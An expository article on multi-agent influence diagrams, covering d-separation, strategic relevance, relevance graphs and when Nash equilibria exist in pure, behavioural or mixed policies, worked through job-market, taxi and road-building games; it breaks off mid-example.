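# Existence and computation of equilibria in multi-agent influence diagrams

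## What is a multi-agent influence diagram, and what is an equilibrium in one?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, meaning a situation where several agents make decisions and each agent's payoff can depend on what the others do. Each node is a variable that represents a chance event, a decision or a payoff. The arrows show which variables depend on which, and what each agent knows when it decides. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

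Koller and Milch (2001) introduced the format in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, and Koller and Milch (2003) is a journal version with the same title. They wanted to make equilibria easier to compute. Most algorithms at the time worked on a table of every complete plan open to every player, and such tables become unmanageable even for games of modest size. More recently, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the format to groups of agents that learn by trial and error.

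### The job-market game

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) works through a small hiring game of the kind economists call a signalling game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated system that receives information about the worker's education but not their temperament.

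A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for rejecting a hard worker, because it missed an opportunity, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

| Temperament | Education | Firm offers the job | Firm rejects |
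|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | University | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | None | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | University | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | None | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm's payoff is the same whether or not the worker has a degree, so a degree can matter to the firm only as evidence about temperament.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

Leave strategy aside for a moment, and suppose that the worker and the firm both act from fixed habits. Every variable in the game then has a probability distribution, and a Bayesian network can describe them all together. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links are arrows and that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The variables with arrows into V are V's parents. Each variable comes with a table that gives its probabilities for every setting of its parents, and multiplying the entries gives the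 probability of any complete outcome:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | pa₁) × Pr(v₂ | pa₂) × … × Pr(vₙ | paₙ)

where paₖ stands for the values of the parents of variable k. The saving can be very large. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give the count for yes-or-no variables: a full joint table needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while the network needs 2 to the power of the number of parents, summed over the variables. For twenty variables with at most two parents each, that is 1,048,575 numbers against at most 80.

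The saving comes from the missing arrows, which imply that some variables are independent of others. The test for reading these independencies off the graph is d-separation. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a set Y of variables whose values are known. Y blocks the path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain X → W → Z or a fork X ← W → Z, and W is in Y;
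- the path contains a collider X → W ← Z, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Y.

If Y blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Y in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Y in at least one such distribution, though not necessarily in all.

In the job-market game, temperament influences education and education influences the hiring decision, giving the path temperament → education → job. Knowing education blocks this path. The other paths from temperament to the job pass through a payoff, as in temperament → firm's payoff ← job, and are blocked because the payoff is an unobserved collider. So among graduates, those who got the job are no more likely to be hard-working than those who did not, because the hiring system could base its decision only on the degree.

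Colliders work the opposite way from chains. The path between two causes is blocked until their common effect is observed. Suppose an accountant learns that the firm lost money on an applicant. The firm either hired a lazy worker or rejected a hard-working one, so anyone who knows about the loss and then learns the firm's decision can infer the applicant's temperament exactly.

### Adding decisions and payoffs

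An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision and utility variables added, for a single decision maker. Koller and Milch's step was to assign each decision and each utility to one of several agents. A MAID therefore consists of:

- a set of agents;
- a directed acyclic graph over chance variables, decision variables and utility variables, with each decision and each utility belonging to one agent;
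- a probability table for every chance variable, and for every utility variable a function that fixes its value once its parents have theirs.

Utility variables have no outgoing arrows, and an agent with several of them receives their sum. The diagram does not specify tables for decision variables, because the agents choose those tables.

An arrow into a decision comes from a variable that the agent observes before choosing. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, call such an arrow an information edge. A decision context is one setting of the variables that an agent observes at a decision. The worker has two contexts, "I am hard-working" and "I am lazy", and the firm has two, "degree" and "no degree".

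The job-market diagram has five nodes. Temperament T has an arrow to the education decision E, and E has an arrow to the job decision J. All three have arrows to the worker's payoff, but only T and J have arrows to the firm's. The firm cannot see temperament, because there is no arrow from T to J, and it does not value education for its own sake, because there is no arrow from E to its payoff.

Koller and Milch's introductory example gives one agent two decisions. Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden is in the way. She first decides whether to poison it. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick when he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. The diagram represents each of these facts about who knows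 what by the presence or absence of one arrow.

### The diagram and the game tree

The older way to write down such a game is as a tree, which game theorists call the extensive form. Play starts at the root. Each node is a move by an agent or by chance, each branch is one possible outcome of that move, and each leaf gives the final payoffs. If an agent cannot tell two nodes apart, they belong to the same information set, and the agent must behave the same way at both.

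*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) draws the hiring game as both a tree and a diagram. The tree has a coin toss at the root, two nodes for the worker, four for the firm in two information sets, and eight leaves. The diagram combines the firm's four nodes into one. In the tree, a reader has to compare payoffs across the leaves to see that the firm does not care about degrees.

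The difference in size grows quickly, and the recipe for turning a diagram into a tree makes the reason plain. List the variables in an order that puts parents before children, then split the tree on each variable in turn. Two nodes for the same decision go into one information set exactly when they agree on everything the agent observes there. A variable in the diagram covers all its contexts at once, whereas a tree node covers a single history of play. Each further yes-or-no variable therefore doubles the number of branches. (Chance variables that no decision depends on for information can stay out of the tree, averaged into the payoffs.)

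Koller and Milch illustrate this with a road being built from north to south past plots of land belonging to n owners. When the road reaches an owner's plot, the owner decides what to build, knowing how suitable the land is and what stands on the two plots immediately to the north. Each owner's payoff depends on their land, what they build, and what the neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road build. With three kinds of building, three kinds of land and ten owners, the game tree has 9¹⁰ leaves, about 3.5 billion, while the diagram has thirty nodes. Each owner has at most 27 decision contexts and a payoff table of at most 243 entries, and each additional owner adds three more nodes of the same kind.

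That compactness depends on owners seeing little. In a later variant, Milch and Koller let each owner see every building to the north, which gives an owner in row k of the road 3^(2k − 1) contexts. By the tenth row that is over a billion, and the table for the owner's decision rule has to cover all of them, even though the graph still looks tidy.

Trees also have an advantage in lopsided games, where some decisions arise only after particular earlier moves. Koller and Milch acknowledge that a naive diagram of such a game can be exponentially larger than its tree. Hammond and colleagues describe how to avoid this by storing each variable's probabilities in a small tree instead of a full table, so that the diagram never needs more space than the game tree. Koller and Milch proved that converting between diagrams and trees preserves every agent's payoffs, and Hammond and colleagues proved that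 the equilibria also correspond.

### Decision rules and policies

A decision rule for a decision D gives, for each decision context, a probability distribution over the available actions. It has the same form as the probability table of a chance variable, so once every decision has a rule, the MAID simply is a Bayesian network. An agent's policy covers all of its decisions, and a policy profile π consists of one policy for each agent. (Koller and Milch write "strategy" where later papers write "policy".)

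Policies come in three kinds, which differ in how the agent randomises.

- A pure policy fixes one action for each context. The worker has four: always study, never study, study only if hard-working, study only if lazy.
- A behavioural policy randomises independently at each decision, with probabilities that may vary with the context. For the worker it amounts to two numbers, the chance of studying if hard-working and the chance of studying if lazy.
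- A mixed policy makes a single random draw at the start, which selects a whole pure policy for the agent to follow.

Usage is not uniform, and some authors call any rule that randomises "mixed".

For an agent with one decision, behavioural and mixed policies can produce the same behaviour, because only one context arises in any play of the game. With two decisions, a mixed policy can produce behaviour that no behavioural policy can. For example, suppose an agent must choose left or right twice and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. With a mixed policy, it can toss one coin at the start and then go left both times or right both times. A behavioural policy randomises independently at each choice, so if it sometimes gives left-left and sometimes right-right, it will also sometimes give left-right.

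An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ so that, at each one, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. In the diagram, this means that Dⱼ and all its parents are parents of Dₖ whenever j < k. For Alice to have perfect recall, the diagram needs an arrow from her poisoning decision to her patio decision. With such an arrow, the left-or-right agent can toss its coin at the first choice and copy the result at the second. Hammond and colleagues proved that, for any agent with perfect recall, every mixed policy has a behavioural counterpart that yields the same probabilities for all outcomes, whatever the other agents do. Without perfect recall, even the existence of an equilibrium can depend on which kind of policy the agents use.

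### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A policy profile π gives every complete outcome v of the game a probability. It is the Bayesian-network product again, with the agents' rules filling the gaps:

Pr^π(v) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D)

The first product runs over the chance and utility variables V and the second over the decisions D. Agent i's expected utility is the average of its total payoff under these probabilities:

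EUᵢ(π) = Σ_U Σ_u u · Pr^π(U = u)

where U runs over agent i's utility variables and u over the values that each can take.

Now fix the policies of everyone except agent i, and write them π₋ᵢ. The other agents' decisions then behave like chance variables, and agent i faces a decision problem with no other players in it. A policy that maximises its expected utility in that problem is a best response to π₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. That is, for every agent i and every alternative policy σᵢ,

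EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The definition of an equilibrium covers changes by one agent at a time. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents, and a diagram can have more than one.

Some games have an equilibrium only if the agents randomise. Milch and Koller describe a movie star and a robot who choose between two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star does, but the star wants to avoid the robot. If either favours one restaurant, the other can exploit this, so in the only equilibrium each chooses between the restaurants with equal probability.

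### Two equilibria of the job-market game

In the job-market game, the firm's best decision depends only on q, the probability that an applicant is hard-working given what the firm can see. The expected payoff is 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 from hiring and −q from rejecting. Hiring is therefore better when 5q − 2 > −q, or q > 1/3, and the firm is indifferent when q = 1/3.

**(a) Nobody studies and the firm always hires.** No applicant has a degree, so the lack of one is not evidence of anything, and q stays at 1/2, which is above 1/3. The firm earns 1/2 on average by hiring and would earn −1/2 by rejecting, so it has no reason to change. The worker gets 5. A worker who studied would get the same job, but the cost of university would leave 4 for a hard worker and 3 for a lazy one, so neither type gains by studying.

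**(b) Everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates.** Every applicant has a degree, so a degree is again no evidence of whether a worker is hard-working or lazy. For graduates q is 1/2, and the firm is right to hire them. A hard worker gets 4 by studying and a lazy one gets 3, but either would get 0 without a degree, so the worker does not deviate either.

In (b), every applicant has a degree, so the firm's rule of refusing applicants without one never lowers its payoff, and Nash equilibrium requires no further justification for the rule. The firm need not always refuse, either. Hammond and colleagues calculate that (b) remains an equilibrium as long as the firm would hire non-graduates with probability at most 3/5, the point at which a lazy worker would do equally well by skipping university.

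Everyone gets hired in both equilibria. The worker's expected payoff is 5 in (a) and 3.5 in (b), because getting a degree from which the firm learns nothing lowers the payoff by 1.5 on average.

A third pattern, in which hard workers study, lazy workers do not, and the firm hires only graduates, is not an equilibrium. A lazy worker who switched to university would get a job worth 5 at a cost of 2, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Hammond and colleagues do find an equilibrium with partial sorting, in which lazy workers never study, hard workers study half the time, and the firm hires all graduates and four-fifths of non-graduates. Half of the hard workers and all of the lazy ones then have no degree, so q for a non-graduate is 1/3 and the firm is willing to randomise. A hard worker is also willing to randomise, because studying and not studying both give 4. The worker's expected payoff is 4.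 The firm's is 1/2, the same as in (a) and (b), so the firm gains nothing even though a degree now carries some information.

We could not have found any of these profiles by solving for one player's rule first, because the firm needs the worker's rule to calculate q and the worker needs the firm's rule to know what a degree is worth.

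## When does one decision depend on another?

In other games, we can settle one player's rule before looking at the other's. Hammond and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis, run by different companies, on a road with an expensive hotel and a cheap hotel side by side. The first taxi parks in front of one hotel, and the second sees where it parked before choosing. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but if both taxis wait at the same hotel, each is less likely to get a passenger.

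The second taxi can find its best rule without knowing the first taxi's policy. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second gets 3 by parking at the cheap one and 2 by joining it. If the first taxi is at the cheap hotel, the expensive one is free and the second should go there. The first taxi has a harder problem, because its best choice depends on how the second will respond. If the second always parks at the expensive hotel, the first should take the cheap one, and if the second always parks at the cheap hotel, the first should take the expensive one. We therefore solve for the second taxi's rule first and use it to find the first taxi's rule, which reverses the order of play.

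Koller and Milch made this difference precise with the concept of strategic relevance, which they found a way to detect from the diagram's arrows alone.

### The definition

A decision rule at a decision D is optimal for a policy profile π if, with all the rules in π at other decisions held fixed, no other rule at D would give the agent a higher expected utility. This is a weaker requirement than a best response because the agent's own rules at its other decisions are also held fixed.

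D strategically relies on D′, or equivalently D′ is strategically relevant to D, if there are two profiles π and π′ that differ only in the rule at D′, and a rule δ for D, such that

- δ is optimal for π;
- δ is not optimal for π′, and neither is any other rule that agrees with δ in every decision context with positive probability under π.

The Koller and Milch definition of 2001 required only that δ be optimal for π and not for π′. Their 2003 version added the clause about other rules, which solves a problem that the taxi game illustrates. Suppose that under π the first taxi always parks at the expensive hotel, and let δ be the second taxi's rule "always park at the cheap hotel". This rule would be a poor response to a taxi at the cheap hotel, but it is still optimal for π because the first taxi is never there. Now let π′ be the same profile except that the first taxi always parks at the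 cheap hotel. Under π′, δ puts both taxis at the cheap hotel and is no longer optimal. By the 2001 definition the second taxi would therefore rely on the first, even though it can see where the first has parked.

With the added clause, this example no longer counts as dependence. The rule "park at whichever hotel the first taxi did not choose" agrees with δ in the only context that arises under π, and it is also optimal for π′. δ fails under π′ only because it prescribes a poor choice in a context that does not arise under π, and the second taxi could have avoided that choice without knowing the first taxi's policy.

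The clause has to refer to probabilities under π, the original profile. Hammond and colleagues print π′ here, which would make the clause redundant. Any rule that agrees with δ in every context that can arise under π′ gives the same expected utility as δ under π′, so if δ is not optimal for π′, such a rule cannot be optimal either.

### From the definition to a test

Nobody could check the definition directly, since it involves every possible pair of profiles. Koller and Milch's shortcut starts from the comparison that an agent has to make at D. In a context pa_D, the value of an action d is

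Σ_U Σ_u u · Pr(U = u | d, pa_D)

where U runs over the agent's utility variables that lie downstream of D, meaning that a route along the arrows leads to them from D. The agent's other utility variables drop out because nothing it does at D can change them. A rule is optimal exactly when, in every context with positive probability, it chooses only among the actions with the highest value. The rule at D′ can therefore matter at D only by changing the conditional probabilities in this formula.

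Whether one variable's table can change a conditional probability is a question about Bayesian networks, and Geiger, Verma and Pearl had answered it in 1990. Attach a new parent N to D′, and let the values of N stand for the different rules that the agent might use there. If N is independent of the relevant utilities once D and its observations are known, then switching between rules at D′ makes no difference to the comparison at D. This gives Koller and Milch's graphical criterion:

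**D′ is s-reachable from D if N is not d-separated from the agent's utility variables downstream of D, given D and the parents of D.**

The new parent is needed because an action differs from the rule that produced it. The hiring firm sees whether a worker has a degree, but not the rule the worker used to decide whether to get one.

### The test on the taxi game

Let A be the first taxi's decision and B the second's. The second taxi sees the first taxi's decision, so the diagram has an arrow from A to B. It also has arrows from each decision to both payoffs.

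To test whether B relies on A, we attach N to A. The second taxi knows A and B, and the relevant utility is its own payoff. Every path from N starts N → A and then leaves A along an outgoing arrow, either straight to a payoff or through B. A is therefore the middle of a chain on every path, and because A is known, it blocks them all. N is d-separated from the second taxi's payoff, so B does not rely on A.

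To check whether A relies on B, we add N as a parent of B. The first taxi knows only A, so B is unknown and the chain N → B → first taxi's payoff is open. Therefore, A relies on B.

### The test on the job-market game

In this diagram the arrows run T → E → J (temperament, education, job), and the firm's payoff depends only on T and J.

The worker's decision depends on the firm's, as the first taxi's depends on the second's. When N is attached to J, and T and E are known, the path N → J → worker's payoff is open. So a worker who is considering university needs to know how the firm will respond to the degree.

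To check the firm's reliance on the worker, attach N to E. The firm knows E and J. The path N → E → J → firm's payoff is a chain through E, which is known, so E blocks it. If this were the only path, the firm would be in the second taxi's position. But there is another:

N → E ← T → firm's payoff

Here E is a collider, and observing it opens the path through it. T is a fork that the firm does not observe, so the rest of the path is open too. The firm relies on the worker's rule because that rule determines what education indicates about the hidden temperament.

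Given the payoffs, the firm should hire every graduate if only hard workers study and reject every graduate if only lazy workers study, even though it sees the same degree in both cases.

If the firm could also observe temperament, T would block the path. The firm could then choose its rule without considering how workers decide about university, though the workers' decision would still depend on the firm's rule.

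### Observing a decision and relying on it

Unlike in the taxi example, an agent can rely on a decision it sees, as Koller and Milch show with a simple card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees the bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet too. The card affects both payoffs. As in the hiring game, the observed decision is a collider, and what a bet reveals about the card depends on which cards the first player bets on.

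An agent does not always rely on a decision it cannot see. In the story of Alice's patio, Bob cannot see whether Alice poisoned his tree, but he can see whether the tree is sick. Poison affects the tree's survival only through the sickness, so knowing Alice's rule for poisoning would not help him decide whether to call a tree doctor. Alice, however, relies on Bob's decision in both of hers. When she decides whether to poison the tree, she needs to know how likely he is to call the doctor. When she decides whether to build, she has seen whether the doctor came, and what she can infer from that about the tree's health depends on the circumstances in which Bob would call.

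Even when two agents move simultaneously, reliance need not run in both directions. If one agent's payoff does not depend on the other's action, no path leads from the other's decision rule to that payoff, and the first agent can ignore that rule.

### What the test guarantees

Koller and Milch proved that s-reachability is a sound and complete test of whether one decision relies on another. Soundness means that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D′, whatever probabilities and payoffs go with the diagram. Completeness means that if D′ is s-reachable from D, then D relies on D′ for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs in the same diagram.

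Completeness thus guarantees only that the influence is possible in a diagram of that shape. The numbers in a particular game may cancel it. Suppose that hiring a lazy worker gave the firm 1 instead of −2. Hiring would then be better than rejecting for both types of worker, so the firm should hire everyone regardless of how workers choose their education. The graph would be unchanged, so E would still be s-reachable from J. Any test that uses only the graph must give the same answer for both versions of the game.

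A negative result is therefore stronger than a positive one, because a missing connection rules out dependence whatever the numbers are, even if nobody has measured them yet. When there is a connection, one decision may depend on the other, and we have to check the payoffs to find out.

One decision can rely on another even when an agent could choose an optimal rule without knowing the other agent's rule. Hammond and colleagues describe two governments whose security agencies each use an algorithm to decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. In their version, attacking is never worse for an agency than holding back, so an agency can ignore its rival's policy and still act optimally by attacking. Yet each decision relies on the other, because holding back is also optimal against an agency that never attacks, but not against one that does. Koller and Milch explain relevance informally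 as what an agent needs to know to optimise its decision. Under the formal definition, which is slightly broader in cases like this, a decision relies on another if the other agent's rule can change which rules are optimal, even if one of them remains optimal throughout.

### The relevance graph

The relevance graph of a game has a node for each decision and an edge from D′ to D when D relies on D′. An edge from D′ to D therefore means that choosing a rule for D requires knowing the rule for D′. The graph of the taxi game has a single edge, from the second taxi to the first, opposite to the arrow between them in the diagram. The graph of the job-market game has an edge in each direction.

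Papers differ on the direction of edges in the relevance graph. Koller and Milch drew them from D to D′ in 2001 but reversed them in 2003, explaining that this makes a parent in the relevance graph more like a parent in a Bayesian network. Hammond and colleagues returned to the older direction in 2021 because it suited their treatment of subgames, then used the newer one in 2023. The taxi game can help readers check which convention a paper uses, since the second taxi is the one that does not rely on anybody.

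Building the graph takes little computation and doesn't involve the probability tables or the game tree. According to Fox and colleagues, the s-reachability test takes time linear in the size of the diagram, counting both variables and arrows. A single search can find all the decisions on which a given decision relies, so building the whole graph takes one search per decision. Koller and Milch put the total time at quadratic in the number of variables.

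Koller and Milch proved that two rules cannot matter jointly at D if neither matters alone, so it is enough for each edge to concern only a pair of decisions. The idea of the proof is to change the irrelevant rules one at a time. If every action has some chance of being taken, every context remains possible, so each change leaves the same rules optimal at D, and so does the whole series.

### Cycles and components

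A strategic cycle is a directed cycle in the relevance graph. The job-market game has the shortest possible one, in which education and hiring rely on each other. We can't solve any decision on a cycle first, because each one requires the rule for another decision on the cycle. The patio story has no cycle, even though Alice and Bob each know things the other doesn't. We can find Bob's rule for the doctor first, then Alice's rule for building, and then her rule for poisoning. A game with no strategic cycles has sufficient information, a condition used in the existence results.

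Most large games fall between these extremes, with some decisions on cycles and others not. A component is a maximal set of decisions that can all reach one another along the edges of the relevance graph. A decision that lies on no cycle is a component by itself.

In the road game, an owner relies on the decision across the road, which is simultaneous, and on the decision immediately to the south, which comes later. Both affect the owner's payoff, and the owner can observe neither. The owner does not rely on the neighbours to the north, whose buildings are already standing. As in the job-market game, those neighbours acted on private information, and their buildings reveal some of it. But the suitability of a northern plot does not affect the payoff of the owner further south, so the path that opens at the collider does not reach that payoff. The components are the pairs of plots that face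 each other. Ten owners form five pairs, and each pair relies only on the pair to its south.

Drawing each component as a single node gives the condensed relevance graph, which has no cycles. If two components could reach each other, all their decisions could reach one another, so they would be a single component. The components of every game can therefore be ordered, even when decisions within a component depend on each other, and algorithms use this order to solve one component at a time.

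### The mechanised graph

The relevance graph shows only decisions. But an agent's best rule also depends on the game's probabilities and payoffs, and sometimes we want to know what happens when one of those changes. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a supply chain in which one company's production is disrupted. The effect on the whole chain depends on whether the other companies know about the disruption and how they change their strategies.

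The mechanised graph extends the original diagram to cover such questions. It gives every variable a new parent, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism of a chance or utility variable is its probability table or payoff function. Edges also run into each decision rule from the mechanisms that are relevant to it. To find these mechanisms, Hammond and colleagues extended Koller and Milch's test from decisions to all variables and called the result r-reachability. As before, the test attaches a new parent to the variable and checks whether that parent is d-separated from the agent's downstream utilities given the decision and its observations.

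In the job-market game, the test gives these edges:

| Decision rule | Mechanisms on which it relies |
|---|---|
| Worker's rule for education | Firm's rule for hiring; worker's payoff function |
| Firm's rule for hiring | Worker's rule for education; firm's payoff function; share of hard workers |

The firm's payoff function has no edge to the worker's rule. It matters to the worker only because it influences how the firm hires, and a worker who already knows the firm's rule doesn't need to know it, as Hammond and colleagues point out. The share of hard workers matters to the firm, which would do better to reject everyone if education were uninformative and fewer than a third of applicants were hard-working. The share doesn't matter to the worker, who already knows whether they are hard-working.

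That last result depends on the clause about contexts of zero probability. Hammond and colleagues also consider a broader kind of relevance, in which an agent may do anything in contexts that never arise. The share of hard workers then becomes relevant to the worker's rule, because if there were no lazy workers, any instruction for them would be as good as any other. The corresponding graphical test also counts a mechanism as relevant if it can change the probabilities of what the agent observes. The second taxi relies on the first by this broader standard, as it did under the 2001 definition.

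### What a strategic cycle does not imply

The original diagram has no cycles, even when the decision rules depend on each other in a cycle. In each play of the job-market game, temperament comes first, then education, then the hiring decision. The hiring decision comes too late to affect the worker's education, but the worker's expectation of the firm's rule can affect it, because the worker has that expectation before choosing. The cycle means that the two rules have to fit each other, as the values of x and y do in a pair of simultaneous equations.

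A strategic cycle can have one solution or several. The movie star and the robot, who choose restaurants at the same time, each rely on the other, and their game has exactly one equilibrium. The cyberattack game has two, one in which both agencies attack and one in which neither does. The job-market game has at least three. A cycle between different agents does not prevent an equilibrium from existing. Existence is in doubt only when a single agent's own decisions form a cycle, which means that the agent lacks sufficient recall.

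## When is an equilibrium guaranteed to exist?

Every finite game has an equilibrium if its agents may use mixed policies. John Nash proved this in 1950, and his result covers any MAID whose variables each have finitely many values. But mixed policies are unwieldy. In the road game, an owner with three kinds of building and 27 decision contexts has 3²⁷ pure policies, about 7.6 trillion, and a mixed policy assigns a probability to each. A behavioural policy for the same owner takes 54 numbers, two for each context. Fox and colleagues give a three-part result on when a simpler kind of policy is enough.

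| Cycles in the relevance graph | Name of the condition | An equilibrium exists in |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | Sufficient information | Pure policies |
| None among any one agent's own decisions | Sufficient recall | Behavioural policies |
| Any | No condition | Mixed policies |

A program can check for sufficient information and sufficient recall using the relevance graph. Each is weaker than an older condition from game trees. Perfect information, where every agent sees everything that has happened so far, implies sufficient information, and perfect recall implies sufficient recall.

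Fox and colleagues give an example with sufficient but not perfect information. A self-driving taxi knows whether it has met its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer a passenger a discount. The passenger sees the price but not the quota. Since the quota affects only the taxi's payoff, the passenger can choose a decision rule without considering why the taxi set that price. The relevance graph has one edge, from the passenger's decision to the taxi's, so the game has a pure equilibrium.

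The job-market game has a cycle and so lacks sufficient information (although Fox's thesis says in one place that it has sufficient information). It does have sufficient recall, because each agent makes only one decision. The same is true of the game with the movie star and the robot, whose only equilibrium involves random choices. A game that fails a condition may still have the kind of equilibrium that the condition guarantees. The job-market game, for example, has pure equilibria, such as the one where nobody studies and everybody is hired.

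### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

Nash's theorem follows from a result about sets that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let S be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point s of S a set F(s) of points of S. Suppose that

- F(s) is never empty;
- F(s) is always convex;
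- F has a closed graph, meaning that if points s₁, s₂, … converge to s, and points t₁, t₂, … with each tₖ in F(sₖ) converge to t, then t is in F(s).

Then some point s* lies in its own set F(s*). Such a point is called a fixed point.

In a game, F(s) is the set of best responses to s, and the example of the robot and the movie star shows why this set has to be convex. Let q be the probability that the star chooses the first restaurant. The robot should go there if q is above 1/2 and to the second restaurant if q is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the robot is indifferent, so it can choose the first restaurant with any probability from 0 to 1. If it had to pick one restaurant for certain, its set of best responses at q = 1/2 would contain only 0 and 1. That set isn't convex, and it leaves out the equilibrium, which lies between them.

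### From Kakutani to Nash

A mixed policy for agent i is a list of probabilities, one for each of its pure policies, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded. It is also convex, because any weighted average of two mixed policies is a mixed policy. The agent's pure policies alone don't form a convex set if the agent has more than one. Let S be the set of all mixed policy profiles. For each profile μ in S, let F(μ) be the set of all profiles in which each agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies in μ.

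Agent i's expected utility is a weighted average of its payoffs from the pure profiles. Each profile's weight is the product of the probabilities that the agents assign to their own parts of it, so only one factor comes from agent i. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's expected utility is therefore linear in its own probabilities, which implies that Kakutani's three requirements hold.

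- F(μ) is not empty, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.
- F(μ) is convex, because a linear function that takes its maximum at two points also takes it everywhere on the line between them.
- F has a closed graph. If each νₖ does at least as well against μₖ as any fixed alternative does, the inequality survives in the limit, because expected utility is continuous in everyone's probabilities.

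So there is a profile μ* in F(μ*), and it is a Nash equilibrium.

Behavioural policies meet almost all of these requirements. They also form a closed, bounded and convex set, and expected utility is still continuous. But the sets of best responses may not be convex, because an agent with two decisions contributes two factors to each product. Suppose the agent who chooses left or right twice without remembering the first choice receives utility 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" are both optimal, but the behavioural policy halfway between them tosses a fresh coin each time and has an expected utility of only 1/2.

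### A pure equilibrium by working backwards

With sufficient information, we can find an equilibrium by generalising backward induction, so the existence proof doesn't need a fixed-point theorem. Koller and Milch trace backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. In this proof and the later one for sufficient recall, we use the s-reachability test to determine the edges of the relevance graph.

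Since the graph has no cycle, we can list the decisions as D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ so that each relies only on decisions earlier in the list. We first give every decision a provisional rule that gives every action some chance of being taken. At D₁, we replace the provisional rule with a rule δ₁ that picks an action of highest value in each context, breaking ties in any way. We then choose δ₂ at D₂ in the same way, with δ₁ in place and provisional rules everywhere else, and continue to the end of the list. Each step compares finitely many actions in each context, so every δₖ is pure.

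The provisional rules ensure that every context that could still arise at Dₖ has positive probability when we choose δₖ. Later steps change only decisions that Dₖ does not rely on, and these cannot affect the values of Dₖ's actions. So δₖ is optimal whatever rules later decisions in the list receive.

An agent also cannot gain by changing several of its rules at once. Suppose it switches to another policy, then restores its original rules one by one in the order of the list. When it restores δₖ, every decision before Dₖ already has its δ rule, so δₖ is optimal at that point and restoring it cannot lower the agent's expected utility. The agent therefore does at least as well with its original rules as with the other policy, so the profile δ₁, …, δₘ is a Nash equilibrium.

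In the patio story, the order (Bob's rule, then Alice's rule for building, then her rule for poisoning) depends on Alice remembering whether she poisoned the tree. If she forgot, she would have to infer the tree's health partly from her own rule for poisoning, so her two decisions would rely on each other.

### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

When several agents' decisions form a cycle, there may be no decision to start the list with. For agents with perfect recall, the traditional way to obtain a behavioural equilibrium is to convert the mixed equilibrium that Nash's theorem provides. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that this conversion is possible in game trees, and Hammond and colleagues proved the corresponding result for MAIDs.

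Suppose an agent has drawn one of its pure policies at random and is now at decision D. Its context records what it has chosen so far and what it knew at the time, so some of its pure policies fit this record and others do not. The converted rule gives action d the probability

(total probability of the pure policies that fit the record and choose d here) ÷ (total probability of the pure policies that fit the record).

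If no pure policy with positive probability fits the record, the agent can choose any action, and Hammond and colleagues have it choose uniformly at random. The probability of a whole sequence of choices is the product of these fractions. The numerator at each decision cancels with the denominator at the next, so the product reduces to the total probability of the pure policies that produce the sequence. The behavioural policy therefore gives every outcome the same probability as the mixed policy, whatever the other agents do.

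Converting every agent's policy in a mixed equilibrium to a behavioural policy leaves expected utilities unchanged. If some agent could then gain by switching to another behavioural policy, it could have made the same gain in the original equilibrium by switching to a mixed policy that draws an action for every context in advance, using the same probabilities. That would contradict the equilibrium, so the converted profile is an equilibrium too.

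### Where the conversion fails

Perfect recall implies sufficient recall. If an agent remembers an earlier decision and everything it knew when making it, those memories block every path by which the earlier decision rule could be relevant to the current decision. The converse is false, and Fox's thesis gives an example where an agent has sufficient recall but Kuhn's conversion is impossible.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says yes or no. It then says yes or no again, remembering its first answer but not the result of the toss. Its payoff depends only on the two answers. The second decision does not rely on the first, because the agent remembers its first answer and the coin affects the payoff only through that answer. The first decision does rely on the second, so the graph of these dependencies has one edge and no cycle.

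Consider a mixed policy that gives probability 1/2 to each of two plans:

- say yes on heads and no on tails, then repeat the first answer;
- say yes whatever the coin shows, then say no.

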